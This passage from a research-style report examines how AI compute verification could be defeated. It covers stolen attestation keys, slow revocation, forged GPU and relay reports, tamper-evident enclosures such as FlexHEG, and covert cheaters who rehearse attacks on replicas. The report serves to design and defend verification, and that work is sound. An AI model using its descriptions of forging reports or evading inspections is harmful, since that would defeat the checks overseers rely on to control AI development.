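| A server's own certified key | One server | False reports in that server's name | The owner of that server |

### Still trusted after disclosure

SGX.Fail, a 2022 survey by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues in *SoK*, examined how quickly TCB recovery works. The attacks they studied were public, and Intel had usually written a fix. But under EPID the fix had to arrive in the BIOS, the firmware that starts the computer. An ordinary operating-system update could not raise a machine's security version, because the processor derives its keys before the operating system starts. Each motherboard manufacturer tests its own BIOS updates, and owners usually install them by hand.

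The team downloaded every BIOS update it could find from six manufacturers and searched them for fixes to six major SGX vulnerabilities. It found about 5,300 cases in which an update first fixed one of these flaws on a particular product. The median delay after public disclosure ranged from 25 days at HP to 125 at Lenovo, and the median manufacturer took 52 days. These figures are optimistic because they leave out products that never received a fix and owners who never installed one. By comparison, the survey cites earlier research finding that developers had fixed 78.8% of catalogued software flaws by the day of disclosure.

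Intel allowed for the delay by continuing to trust machines it knew to be vulnerable. Researchers told Intel about a flaw called ÆPIC Leak in December 2021 and published it on 9 August 2022, along with code that exploited it. Two months later, Intel's service still gave affected machines the status "TRUSTED". Intel had planned to withdraw that status by 7 March 2023, 210 days after publication. After hearing from van Schaik and colleagues, it brought the date forward to 29 November 2022 for some platforms, but only to January 2023 for popular servers and desktops.

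According to *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, the SGX.Fail team's public summary, the delay was meant to give vendors time to update their machines. The ninety days' notice in the AACS licence served the same purpose. In both cases an attacker could keep using a known break while honest users updated.

### A disc player and a blockchain

Van Schaik and colleagues then tested two products that depended on SGX. One was CyberLink's PowerDVD, the only software licensed to play ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on a PC. It kept the disc keys inside an enclave, and CyberLink's server sent them only to machines that passed attestation.

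Intel had in effect revoked the old version by marking machines that ran it as out of date. CyberLink accepted those machines anyway, because rejecting them would have meant telling customers to update their BIOS before they could watch a film. The researchers took attestation keys from an unpatched processor that was still vulnerable to Foreshadow four years after the attack was published. With those keys, they got CyberLink's server to send genuine disc keys to a program running outside SGX, then played a disc on a Linux computer that had no SGX support.

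The other product was Secret Network, the blockchain whose test network later released its master key to the WireTap researchers. The WireTap attack required an interposer, but in 2022 software alone was enough to extract the main network's key. Van Schaik and colleagues bought a cheap PC that was vulnerable to ÆPIC Leak and registered it as a node by following the public instructions. The PC's enclave received the network's master key, which they then extracted. The key could decrypt every private transaction since the network began, but it did not allow anyone to steal funds directly.

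The researchers contacted Secret Network's developers on 1 October 2022. By 4 October the developers had stopped all new machines from joining, including those of honest operators, by revoking their own credential with Intel's service. On 2 November they began to admit processor types without the flaw.

The freeze could not help with machines that already had the master key. An attacker who had registered a machine before 4 October could extract the key from it months later without contacting the network again. The developers estimated that 4% of registered nodes had been vulnerable, but this figure leaves out anyone who had prepared the attack without registering. SGX.Fail says there is "no way to know for certain" whether somebody had already extracted the key.

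The network later switched to a new master key, which protected new transactions but not earlier ones. Every node still shared one key, so in 2025 the WireTap researchers needed only one forged report to obtain the test network's key. Van Schaik and colleagues had recommended using several keys so that one theft would expose less.

### Flaws shared by a product line

An attacker can also forge a chipmaker's approval without extracting a key. In February 2025 researchers at Google disclosed that AMD's processors used an insecure hash function to check signatures on new microcode. The function was secure only if its key stayed secret, but AMD had taken the key from a published example and reused it across several generations of chips. Someone with administrator rights could therefore make a processor accept microcode that AMD had never signed, including on machines running SEV-SNP.

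SEV-SNP is supposed to stop such an administrator in a cloud, whereas in AI verification the operator has those rights from the start. AMD issued updates, and the attestation report shows whether a machine has them. But the flaw affected whole generations of processors, so a verifier that rejected every machine without the updates would have shut out careful operators along with dishonest ones until they installed them.

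Updates help much less when a secret is fixed in the hardware. Every chip with SGX contains two root keys, which are written into fuses at manufacture. Intel's server keys are derived from them, and Intel signs the derived keys so that it can certify each machine and revoke it if necessary, as Heise's *Intel encryption technology SGX* explains. In August 2024 the researcher Mark Ermolov announced that he had extracted both root keys from Gemini Lake, a family of cheap consumer processors.

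Mithril Security's *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?* said that the extracted keys were encrypted and useless to an attacker, that the chips were at the end of their life, and that nobody needed to take remedial action. Less than two years later, in March 2026, Ermolov announced that he had also extracted the global key that encrypts those keys. No microcode update can rewrite fuses, so a higher security version would not restore trust in Gemini Lake. Mithril Security was right that these chips hardly matter commercially, and nobody has shown the same attack on Intel's server processors.

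### Revocation when the operator is the suspect

When the operator is the adversary, the verifier may never learn that a key needs to be revoked. The film industry knew a key had been stolen because copied films appeared, and it used traitor tracing to identify the key. An AI verifier using modern server attestation knows exactly whose key signed a report, but not whether the chip or a thief used it. If a prover steals a key from its own server and uses it only in that server's name, nothing looks unusual.

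The usual sources of warning are also weak. Van Bulck and colleagues say that Foreshadow leaves no traces in typical log files, and that an attacker who controls the operating system could probably alter any record of it. Cloud customers may hear of a flaw because academic researchers publish it or because an attacker sells the stolen data. A state that discovered a flaw itself would neither publish it nor sell the data. Revocation works best when the discoverer wants to publicise the break. That is true of almost every publicly known case, but probably not of the cases that matter most for an AI agreement.

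Publishing a flaw does not solve the problem if the operator prefers the flawed version. An operator that wants to forge reports can buy vulnerable machines, as van Schaik and colleagues did for their test. It can also plan around the chipmaker's timetable. Intel's original timetable for ÆPIC Leak would have let vulnerable machines keep passing attestation for almost seven months, long enough to start and finish a three-month training run.

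A verifier could shorten the period in which it accepts vulnerable machines by rejecting them on the day of disclosure. But if its honest members use the same processors, their data centres would lose certification too. At the patching pace van Schaik and colleagues measured, the median manufacturer would still have no fix for half of its products after seven weeks. Large data centres probably patch faster than PC owners, since they have staff for it and direct contact with the chipmakers. Even so, stopping every certified training run for a week would be expensive, and the verifier would come under pressure to wait.

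A dishonest prover could add to that pressure undetected, because its request for more time would look the same as an honest prover's. CyberLink gave in to such pressure when only film discs were at stake. A treaty body would have more at stake on both sides, and its members would include the parties whose machines it was about to reject.

Waiting for a patch would not help against TEE.fail, because Intel cannot repair the memory encryption that the attack exploited on the affected processors. The verifier would have to either reject that generation permanently or accept reports that it knows a prover can forge. Intel faced a similar choice over HDCP and left existing devices in use.

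### Smaller secrets and shorter lives

Giving each chip its own key reduces the damage from a single theft. Van Schaik and colleagues advised CyberLink to divide its customers into small groups with different disc keys, so that it could revoke a leaked key without cutting everyone off. For AI chips, a verifier could combine individual keys with a register like the one Shavit proposes. The verifier could then notice if one server's key signed for more work than one server can do. A prover would have to extract a separate key for each server it wanted to misrepresent.

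Having to extract keys from every server would slow a large developer but might not stop it. At the fifteen minutes reported for TEE.fail, extracting keys from a thousand servers would take about 250 hours, plus the time needed to open each machine. Per-chip keys are much more effective against outsiders than against an operator with access to all of its own chips, because an outsider can use a stolen key only until its owner or the verifier notices a duplicate.

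The verifier can also make updates a condition of certification. Intel now lets the operating system on newer SGX systems install microcode and raise the security version while the machine is running, without waiting for a BIOS update. SGX.Fail suggests that Secret Network could freeze registration automatically whenever somebody publishes a new flaw. An AI agreement could set such a rule in advance, with a fixed deadline, so that members would not have to negotiate each revocation while one of them might be exploiting the flaw. The interruption would still affect honest operators, but they could plan for it by keeping processors of more than one type.

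Short-lived certificates would limit how long a stolen key remains useful if nobody notices the theft. If certificates expired daily, the holder of a stolen key would need a new certificate each day, and the issuer could refuse unless the machine met current requirements. Pay television has used a similar idea for decades. Biddle and colleagues describe broadcasters changing their keys every few seconds, and observe that a broadcaster's exposure to piracy is proportional to the number of customers who share a key.

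Daily certificates are vulnerable at renewal, because the issuer has to recognise the machine by some longer-lasting secret. An attacker who also has that secret can renew the certificate as easily as the genuine chip could. The key extracted in TEE.fail was of this kind, since it certifies new attestation keys. Daily certificates would therefore work against somebody who had stolen only the bottom key in the chain, and against an outsider with brief access, but would do little against an operator who can return to the same server every day.

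Intel's newer proposal ties a platform's owner to an identifier that changes when the operator performs a factory reset. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the reset invalidates endorsements of the old identity, and a verifier that checks for current endorsements will reject reports forged under that identity. If an intruder steals a server's keys, the cloud company can recover by resetting the server instead of discarding it. The feature is optional, its tools had not shipped when the post appeared, and AMD had announced no equivalent.

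A reset helps only if the operator wants to recover. A prover that had extracted its own key could refuse to reset, or could reset and then extract the new key from the same unrepaired hardware. The verifier would also have to record which old identity each new one replaced, or a prover caught with a compromised identity might return under a new one.

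## Preventing forbidden use and revealing tampering

Revocation only helps after somebody has stolen a key. A chip's designers can also try to keep the operator from reaching the key, or at least make sure that an inspector can later see that somebody tampered with the chip.

### Resistance, evidence and response

Tamper resistance makes it hard to interfere with a device physically. Tamper evidence means interference leaves a trace, like the broken seal on a medicine bottle. A device with tamper response detects interference as it happens and erases its secrets or disables itself.

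*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains how a response to tampering could work for AI chips. The designer embeds a fine conductive mesh in the walls of a sealed enclosure, and a circuit inside continuously measures the mesh's resistance or capacitance. Drilling through the wall changes the reading. Other sensors detect radiation, lasers, unusual voltages and rapid temperature changes, and a battery keeps them running if the operator unplugs the machine.

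If the chip erases its secrets, the intruder gets a working processor that can no longer sign reports or decrypt stored data. This is enough to prevent forged reports, provided somebody notices that the chip has stopped reporting. Petrie and Aarne suggest that every chip regularly send an "all OK" signal, and that inspectors investigate any chip that stops. But erasure does not prevent forbidden training, because a processor can still multiply matrices without its keys. To prevent that, the chip has to destroy itself, for example by discharging a capacitor through its critical circuits or by permanently setting thousands of tiny one-time switches spread across it.

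A film studio mainly needs players that resist tampering. It never inspects the players in its customers' homes, so it would not see a broken seal, and a single copied film can supply everyone. Players that erase their keys during a break-in would also help.

Tamper evidence is enough for a domestic regulator, which can send inspectors and fine the company. It is also enough for a treaty under which states only verify each other's conduct. Ansari takes the International Atomic Energy Agency as the model, which combines accounts of declared nuclear material with inspections, remote surveillance and environmental sampling. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, add that tamper evidence is enough only if somebody can inspect the chips and the misuse does not have to be stopped immediately.

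Evidence of tampering is not enough for a treaty meant to bind its members in future, because a state that openly withdraws has no reason to worry about broken seals. The chips would have to disable themselves when that state's engineers tried to remove the controls.

Sealed enclosures have protected small cryptographic processors for decades. Petrie and Aarne found four on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American government's standard for such devices. Nobody has publicly broken these four, although researchers extracted a key from an older IBM model. In August 2024 Petrie and colleagues thought it unclear whether a state could defeat the best enclosures, but by April 2025 Petrie and Aarne thought one probably could, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

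AI chips are also harder to enclose. An Nvidia B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which must escape through the walls that block probes. Technicians cannot open a sealed enclosure to replace a failed part, so a large enclosure would need spare chips inside.

Tamper evidence is much easier to add, since nuclear sites already have seals and cameras that inspectors could adapt for data centres. Petrie and Aarne concede that some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but they expect it would be difficult to do this on a large share of a data centre's chips without anyone noticing.

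### How long consoles held out

Games consoles, which run only software that their makers have approved, are the best public test of tamper resistance against an owner.

Microsoft released the original Xbox in November 2001. Within about six months, Andrew Huang, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had recovered the secret key that protected its startup code. Microsoft had hidden the key inside a custom chip, but the console sent it unencrypted to the main processor over a connection that was supposedly too fast for an owner to tap. Customers of server makers later similarly overestimated how much equipment it takes to read a memory bus.

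Sony's PlayStation 3 went on sale in November 2006, and its security held for four years. In December 2010 a group called fail0verflow showed that Sony had reused the same random number when signing software, although its signature scheme requires a new one for each signature. This exposed the private key Sony used to approve software. No enclosure around the console could have prevented this, because Sony made the mistake before the software reached customers.

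The Xbox One, released in November 2013, resisted hacking for more than 12 years. At a conference in 2026, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented what TechSpot describes as the first public, reproducible breach of its hardware defences. The attack induces a physical fault while the chip runs its first startup code, which Microsoft cannot change after manufacture. According to TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked*, the flaw affects only the original model and will help research and preservation more than piracy. Pure Xbox's *The Day Has Finally Arrived* (2026) says that Microsoft engineer Tony Chen explained the security design in a public talk in 2019. The console resisted hacking for more than six years after the talk, which is some evidence that a good design does not have to be secret.

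A lock that held for twelve years, as the Xbox One's did, would probably outlast an AI chip's value to an operator who wanted to cheat. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that a generation of AI chips stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears.

However, the time to failure also depends on how much anyone wanted to break in. Sony let owners run Linux on the PlayStation 3 until April 2010, and fail0verflow argued that hobbyists had little reason to attack it before then. Microsoft likewise gave Xbox One owners a developer mode for running their own programs. A government trying to hide a training run would have a stronger motive and far more money than these hobbyists. The console record also omits breaks that nobody announced.

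### Nvidia's limit on mining

Consoles restrict which programs an owner can run, whereas a rule about AI training would restrict a kind of computation, whoever wrote the program. Nvidia has tried the second kind of restriction on a product it sold by the million.

In early 2021 cryptocurrency miners were buying up graphics cards meant for games. Nvidia designed the driver for its new RTX 3060 card to detect mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and slow it down. According to Notebookcheck, the limit reduced the mining speed from 45–50 million calculations a second to 25 million. Before the launch, Nvidia had promised a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware, according to XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked*. Nvidia also said that owners would not be able to restore the speed by installing an older driver.

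The limiter failed within a month of the launch because of a newer driver. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* reports that Nvidia sent developers and Windows testers a driver without the complete limiter. Nvidia said the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it, but other sites still offered copies. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Cops to Uncapping Crypto Performance on RTX 3060* contrasts this with earlier claims that several layers of security would make the limiter unhackable.

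The handshake is meant to reject drivers that Nvidia did not make, but Nvidia had made this one, so strictly speaking this was not a hack. An AI chip with signed firmware would have the same weakness, because whoever holds the signing key can lift the restriction, by accident or on purpose.

Nvidia later sold revised cards with a new version of the limiter. Miners found partial workarounds, and in May 2022, about 14 months after the first card went on sale, the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed. Ethereum abandoned mining four months later, so the limiter slowed miners for much of the time that Nvidia needed it to.

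| Device | Time to public failure | Kind of error | Who benefited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Xbox | About six months | A secret travelled between chips unencrypted | Linux hobbyists, sellers of modification chips |
| PlayStation 3 | Four years | Sony reused a number in its signatures | Hobbyists and pirates |
| Xbox One | More than 12 years | A physical fault in startup code that nobody can patch | Mainly researchers and preservationists |
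| RTX 3060 mining limiter | Under a month, then 14 months for a full bypass | Nvidia released the wrong code, then miners' software got round the limit | Cryptocurrency miners |

### Laws against breaking locks

The law also protected console makers. In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, or selling tools for doing so. Huang's publisher cancelled his book about the Xbox for fear of liability under this law, and he at first had to sell it himself. When another hacker, George Hotz, published a PlayStation 3 key in January 2011, Sony sued within days. Hotz settled that April and accepted a permanent ban on hacking Sony's products.

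The key stayed online. Anti-circumvention law did little to stop people from discovering flaws, but it made the results harder to sell and riskier to share. That gives a console maker much of the protection it needs, because most customers will not order an illegal chip from abroad and solder it into a console, and the company can tolerate a few thousand skilled owners with modified machines.

A domestic AI regulator could have a similar law. It would probably work better against AI companies than the earlier law did against hobbyists, because a court can reach a company's offices, assets and executives.

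Rival states have no equivalent legal protection against each other's tampering. The World Intellectual Property Organization's 1996 copyright treaty obliges its members to provide legal remedies against circumvention, but these apply to people and companies under each member's own laws. The American statute exempts the government's authorised intelligence work. A state would not prosecute engineers for opening a sealed AI chip on its orders, and no foreign court could stop them.

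The console record is therefore too encouraging as a guide to treaties, since it shows how long hardware lasted when backed by legal penalties. A treaty would need some other penalty, such as sanctions or the loss of access to new chips.

### A guarantee processor in a sealed box

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would apply the console makers' approach to AI chips, with a threat model that already treats the operator as the adversary. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) set out the proposal in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a report commissioned by the British research funding agency ARIA.

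Each AI chip would share a tamper-responsive enclosure with a guarantee processor, a small general-purpose computer with a published design. Data and instructions entering or leaving the enclosure would have to pass through the guarantee processor, so it could monitor the work, encrypt the results so that only approved chips could read them, and sign statements about what the AI chip had done.

To measure the size of a training run, for example, each guarantee processor would record how much computation had gone into an intermediate result and send that figure to the next enclosure along with the result. Adding up these figures, from the random starting weights to the finished model, gives the total for the run. The guarantee processor could then sign a statement that the total was below a limit, without revealing the exact number or anything else about the model.

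If the sensors detected an intrusion, the enclosure would erase the keys of both processors. Its owners could also agree in advance to have it destroy the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues would keep this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. Otherwise a hostile state might find a way to destroy a rival's chips.

The guarantee processor could just verify claims, or it could also enforce rules by blocking forbidden work. The rules would be part of its firmware, and it would install an update only if enough of the authorised parties had signed it. In the 2024 version, Petrie and colleagues propose requiring $k$ signatures out of $n$. Any $k$ parties can then change the rules, and any $n-k+1$ can block a change by refusing to sign. If five states take part and an update needs four signatures, three allies cannot impose a rule on the other two, but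 any two states can block a change.

To keep every chip up to date, Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor stop the AI chip if its owner has not installed an update in, say, three months. Two states could then use their veto to shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign any updates. As a safeguard, owners could always be allowed to return their chips to a basic set of rules, such as a limit on the number of chips in a cluster. That would protect owners from a deadlock, but nobody could revoke the firmware version containing those rules if researchers found a flaw in it.

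Petrie and colleagues are confident that some form of FlexHEG is technically feasible, but they admit that "early versions may need to compromise on security" and on how sophisticated the rules can be. They think the first systems might rely on locks, seals, simple sensors and cameras. In 2024 they described work on a prototype made from ordinary components for less than $5,000. They did not intend it to meet all the security requirements.

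Time is another problem. Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for a wave of data-centre construction. But they roughly estimated that a version built into the chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace ordinary chips from frontier development after a manufacturer started work on it. In April 2026 Ansari still rated the idea as needing research and development. Replacing the network card in existing servers with a guarantee processor would be faster, but an attacker could separate an added part from the AI chip more easily than a built-in one.

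The compromise on security is especially a problem for a treaty, because FlexHEG is supposed to withstand states, and two of its designers, Petrie and Aarne, think states can probably defeat the best enclosures now on the market. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report on a workshop with hardware-security researchers, also lists protection against well-resourced attackers, potentially including states, as an open challenge. Petrie and Aarne would therefore combine the enclosure with random inspections, intelligence work and rewards for whistleblowers, so that a state able to break in would still risk getting caught.

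### Cheats who mind being caught

Cryptographers have a precise model of the covert adversary in Shavit's scheme. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) studies protocols that let people who distrust each other calculate a joint result, such as the winner of an auction, without revealing their private inputs. Earlier designers had mostly assumed one of two kinds of attacker. The first follows the protocol but tries to learn more than it should, an assumption that is too optimistic for many uses. The second may break the protocol in any way, and protocols that withstand it were too slow to be practical.

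A covert adversary falls between these two. Aumann and Lindell thought it a realistic model of business, politics and diplomacy, where people cheat but fear the embarrassment of being caught. They measure a protocol's protection by its deterrence factor $\varepsilon$, a number between 0 and 1. Cheating can still succeed under their definition, but if some strategy would let an attacker cheat successfully with probability $p$, the honest parties must catch the attacker with probability at least $\varepsilon p$.

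Their protocol does this with spot checks. One party prepares several encrypted copies of the calculation. The other party picks all but one at random, has them opened and checked, and uses the last one. If the first party has doctored a single copy, it escapes detection only if that copy is the one left unopened. The chance of catching it is one half with two copies and nine tenths with ten.

Inspectors who open a random sample of AI chips are doing much the same thing. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies the idea to AI agreements between rival states. Cheating does not pay if

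$$q \times P > G$$

where $q$ is the probability of detection, $P$ is the penalty and $G$ is the expected gain. Cankaya points out that an open attacker can try again after every failure, but a covert one loses as soon as it fails to stay hidden once.

Take a data centre with 100,000 chips. Its operator tampers with 1,000 of them to hide a training run worth $1 billion, and inspectors examine each chip with a probability of 1 in 1,000, or about 100 chips in all. If they recognise tampering whenever they see it, the chance that they find at least one altered chip is

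$$q = 1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) applies the same calculation to testing new chips at the factory. With $q$ at 0.63, the penalty has to exceed $1 billion / 0.63, or about $1.6 billion. That is a plausible fine for a large company, and the inspectors check only 0.1% of the chips.

This assumes that the operator keeps the $1 billion even if the inspectors catch it. Aumann and Lindell compare such a rule to letting bank robbers keep the money. They also define a stronger kind of protocol in which a cheater who is caught gains nothing. If the verifier could make the operator delete the forbidden model, the necessary penalty would fall by $1 billion, to about $0.6 billion. But model weights are easy to copy, so the verifier would have trouble confirming that the operator had deleted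 every copy.

Sampling is much less effective when the operator needs only a few chips. If ten are enough, the chance of detection is about 1%, and the penalty would have to exceed $100 billion. Aarne and Petrie note that training a powerful model in secret would take many altered chips, but smuggling a finished model out of a protected system might take only one. Random inspections are therefore a much better defence against secret training than against theft.

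The example also assumes that tampering is visible. An attack like TEE.fail may leave no visible trace, in which case $q$ is close to zero and no penalty is large enough. Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon, "if ever", be able to guarantee that tampering on unguarded hardware is detected. The proposal therefore relies on cameras, sensors or guards from diverse backgrounds to watch the verification equipment, which would mostly be network taps outside the AI chips.

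Deterrence also depends on whether the cheat expects to be caught. Petrie and Aarne cite Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped make cars pass emissions tests they should have failed. The scandal cost the company more than $30 billion, but the threat of punishment had not deterred it, presumably because the people involved thought nobody would find out. A verifier that wants to deter a prover has to demonstrate that its inspections work, preferably by catching test cases it has planted.

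### Practising in private

Cankaya warns that a state acting as a covert adversary could build a replica of the verification system, test attacks on it in secret, and use only those that had proved reliable. Hackers practised on their own consoles in the same way, and Microsoft could not know how often they failed.

The estimate of $q$ is unreliable if a cheat can rehearse its tampering. If a verifier tries twenty kinds of tampering and its inspectors detect nineteen, a cheat that has run the same tests will use the twentieth, so its chance of being detected is not 95%. Aumann and Lindell faced a related problem in the 2007 version of their work. They considered letting honest parties check the messages they received for suspicious patterns, but an attacker who knew the test might be able to evade it.

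A cheat cannot rehearse the inspectors' random choice of chips. Practice does not reduce the chance that inspectors will pick an altered chip, and they could then find any visible trace the tampering left. This is a good reason to spend money on unpredictable inspections as well as on better seals. Cankaya adds that an attack on a well-designed system would have to defeat several layers of defence at once, every time. An attacker can rehearse on a replica to show that this is possible, but the replica may differ from the real site in ways the attacker has missed.

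Keeping the equipment secret would make it harder to rehearse an attack, but that is probably impossible under a treaty, because the members would want to examine the equipment for hidden back doors and are also the most likely attackers. Aarne and Petrie would instead publish the design and give researchers randomly chosen devices to attack, hoping that someone reports a flaw before a state uses it.

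### Telling a fault from a cheat

Under the 2007 definition, honest parties may announce that a participant cheated only if it did. A cryptographic protocol can meet this condition because an honest participant's computer follows exact instructions, but a data centre cannot because its hardware breaks. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, it recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days and attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware problems.

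Cankaya gives the example of a hash mismatch, which could result from cheating, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory, or a bug in the verifier's own software. If a prover knows that it can blame a malfunction, the threat of detection deters it much less. In the example above, if the other parties accepted a finding as proof of cheating only half the time, the penalty would have to double, to about $3.2 billion.

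Treating every fault as a violation would be worse. Suppose that ordinary maintenance damages the seals on 100 of the 100,000 chips, and that the verifier initially thinks there is a 5% chance that the operator has tampered with another 1,000. Inspectors who look at 100 chips would find at least one damaged seal about 10% of the time at an honest site and about 67% of the time at a dishonest one. But because the verifier started out thinking the operator was probably honest, finding a damaged seal raises the chance of cheating only to

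$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.67}{0.05 \times 0.67 + 0.95 \times 0.10} \approx 0.26$$

An accident is still the more likely explanation. The inspectors should check more chips. In a second sample of 1,000, they would expect to find about one damaged seal if the operator was honest and about eleven if it was not, so the result would nearly settle whether the operator was honest.

This only works if the operator lets the inspectors return before it can repair the seals or remove the chips. Petrie and Aarne expect a company might report a few altered devices as lost. They would therefore send failed chips to a trusted facility for destruction, and have each chip log when it was switched off, so the owner would have to explain any gaps.

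False alarms cost more when the chip destroys itself. If 100 false alarms a year each disabled a $30,000 chip, the operator would lose $3 million of hardware a year despite doing nothing wrong, and would have good reason to ask for less sensitive sensors.

Cankaya proposes that the parties test the system beforehand to learn which faults are common. They would also agree on a series of steps, each requiring the prover to disclose more, that must end in a finding of either error or malice. Even an honest state may resist the later steps, because they would expose its training data or its military work to a rival. Its refusal would look much like a cheating state's.

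## A valid report about the wrong machine or the wrong code

An operator can sometimes mislead a verifier with an accurate report, validly signed by a genuine chip, without stealing a key, altering memory or breaking a seal. The report may come from a different machine from the one the verifier has in mind, or it may come from the right machine but the verifier infers more from the hash than it shows.

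### The cuckoo attack

Parno's *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* (2008) pointed out that a TPM's certificate shows only that a key belongs to some genuine TPM, not which computer that TPM is in. Suppose Alice wants to check her laptop for malware before typing a password, so she asks its TPM for a signed report. Malware on the laptop forwards her request to the attacker's computer, which runs exactly the software she hopes to find. That computer's TPM signs a truthful report, the malware passes it back, and Alice concludes that her laptop is clean. Parno called this a cuckoo attack.

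To find the faulty step, Parno wrote Alice's reasoning out in formal logic. A TPM in a physically secure computer is trustworthy, a TPM in the attacker's hands is not, and a computer is as trustworthy as its TPM. Those rules are sound. The trouble comes from one more:

$$\text{CompSaysOn}(c, t) \rightarrow \text{On}(t, c)$$

If computer $c$ claims to contain TPM $t$, Alice accepts that it does. Once the laptop has malware on it, the rules together imply that it is both trusted and untrusted. Parno's cryptographic repair makes the conclusion depend on a person instead:

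$$\text{TrustedPerson}(p) \wedge \text{PersonSaysOn}(p, t, c) \rightarrow \text{On}(t, c)$$

Someone Alice trusts has to vouch that this TPM is in this computer. For example, the manufacturer could print a barcode on the case to identify the machine, and Alice could photograph it. Parno noted that an attacker might cover or replace the barcode on a public terminal.

Disconnecting the laptop from the network does not solve the problem. TPMs are not designed to resist their owners, so the attacker can extract the key from the second TPM and give it to the malware, which can then answer Alice on its own.

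*Misbinding Attacks on Secure Device Pairing and Bootstrapping* (2019) describes a later proposal to split the task in two. The first part, existence checking, uses ordinary attestation to confirm that a genuine chip is running the right software somewhere. The second part, residence checking, confirms that the chip is inside the device in question.

Alice's attacker had to get malware onto her laptop, but a prover under inspection already owns both computers. If an inspector asks for a report from the server in rack 12, a compliant server in rack 3 could answer. Modern server reports identify the processor, so the inspector would notice the substitution if someone trustworthy had recorded which processor is in rack 12. The inspector can't rely on the operator's own inventory, so an inspector would have to open the server and look, taking the role of Parno's trusted person. Even that record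 fails if the operator has extracted the processor's key, as TEE.fail did, because the operator can then produce rack 12's reports anywhere.

### Seven ways to tie a report to a connection

Most users reach the machine they are checking only through TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, and want to know that the TEE in the report is the computer at the other end of the connection. In a relay attack, an attacker in the middle passes the user's challenge to a genuine TEE, returns its report and keeps the user's connection. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) warned about this in an early design for SGX. In a diversion attack, the connection ends at a different machine from the one the user wanted, though that machine may run identical software. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* found diversion attacks on Intel's method of combining attestation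 with TLS and on a draft internet standard.

Sardar (2026), in *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful*, analysed seven ways of tying a report to a connection and found that none of them prevents relay attacks. All seven produce the report during the TLS handshake, the opening exchange in which the two computers agree on keys. Sardar used an automated prover to check a condition that, simplified, is

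$$\text{Client}(e, x) \wedge \text{Server}(e, y) \rightarrow x = y$$

If the client accepts evidence $e$ on a connection with key $x$, and the attested server produced $e$ for a connection with key $y$, then $x$ and $y$ must be the same, or the client is talking to something other than the attested server.

TLS derives several keys in sequence, and the last one matters because it encrypts the user's data. Three of the seven methods tied the report to the first shared secret, and the other four did not do even that. Sardar's improved method tied it to the second stage of the sequence. No method tied it to the last key, because the server sends the report before that key exists.

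The affected products included Meta's private AI service and Edgeless Systems' Contrast. A working group of the Confidential Computing Consortium archived its vulnerable demonstration code on 22 July 2026, and a draft standard was withdrawn the next day. The flaw received a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, partly because it needs no physical access. By September, Sardar had counted two entries in the public catalogue of flaws and nine further advisories, two of them with scores of 9.1.

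Van Lare (2026), writing for Anjuna in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, argues that the fault lies in one kind of protocol, not in the hardware or in attestation. The article responds to some headlines that said confidential computing itself was broken. Anjuna has a product to sell, but the argument is fair, and Sardar also believes that attestation after the handshake can work. Van Lare recommends attesting each enclave first, giving a secret only to those that pass, and building the connection from that secret. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) instead proposes tying attestation to the current connection, without requiring changes to existing applications.

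An inspector who sends secret test questions to a TEE in the prover's data centre needs one of these repairs. But they are designed to keep a third party out of the conversation, and they assume that the enclave's secrets stay in the enclave. *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, a set of slides on the flaw by Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), notes that tying a report to the server's public key gives no protection if anyone else can use the matching private key. Better protocols would stop the prover from exploiting the connection, but a prover with an interposer may still be able to get the private key from the machine.

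### A GPU report from another computer

The same gap exists inside a single server, between the main processor and the GPU. Chuang and colleagues exploited it to pass Nvidia's check with a GPU report from a different computer.

They could do this because the verifier gets its information about the GPU through software on the host. If that software is trustworthy, it can identify the GPU with which it has agreed session keys. A forged host report removes any reason to trust the software, and the GPU's signature alone does not show which server the GPU is attached to.

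This is a serious problem for AI verification because the GPUs do the training. A developer might use the GPUs in a declared hall to produce attestation reports for servers elsewhere. The verifier can limit this by comparing GPU identities across reports, since a GPU used for two servers would appear twice. The developer would then need a genuine GPU for every one it wanted to misrepresent. The verifier can't make this comparison if it collects only a pass or fail for each server.

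### What WhatsApp's auditors found

Suppose the verifier has settled which machine produced the report. The hash still identifies only what somebody chose to measure.

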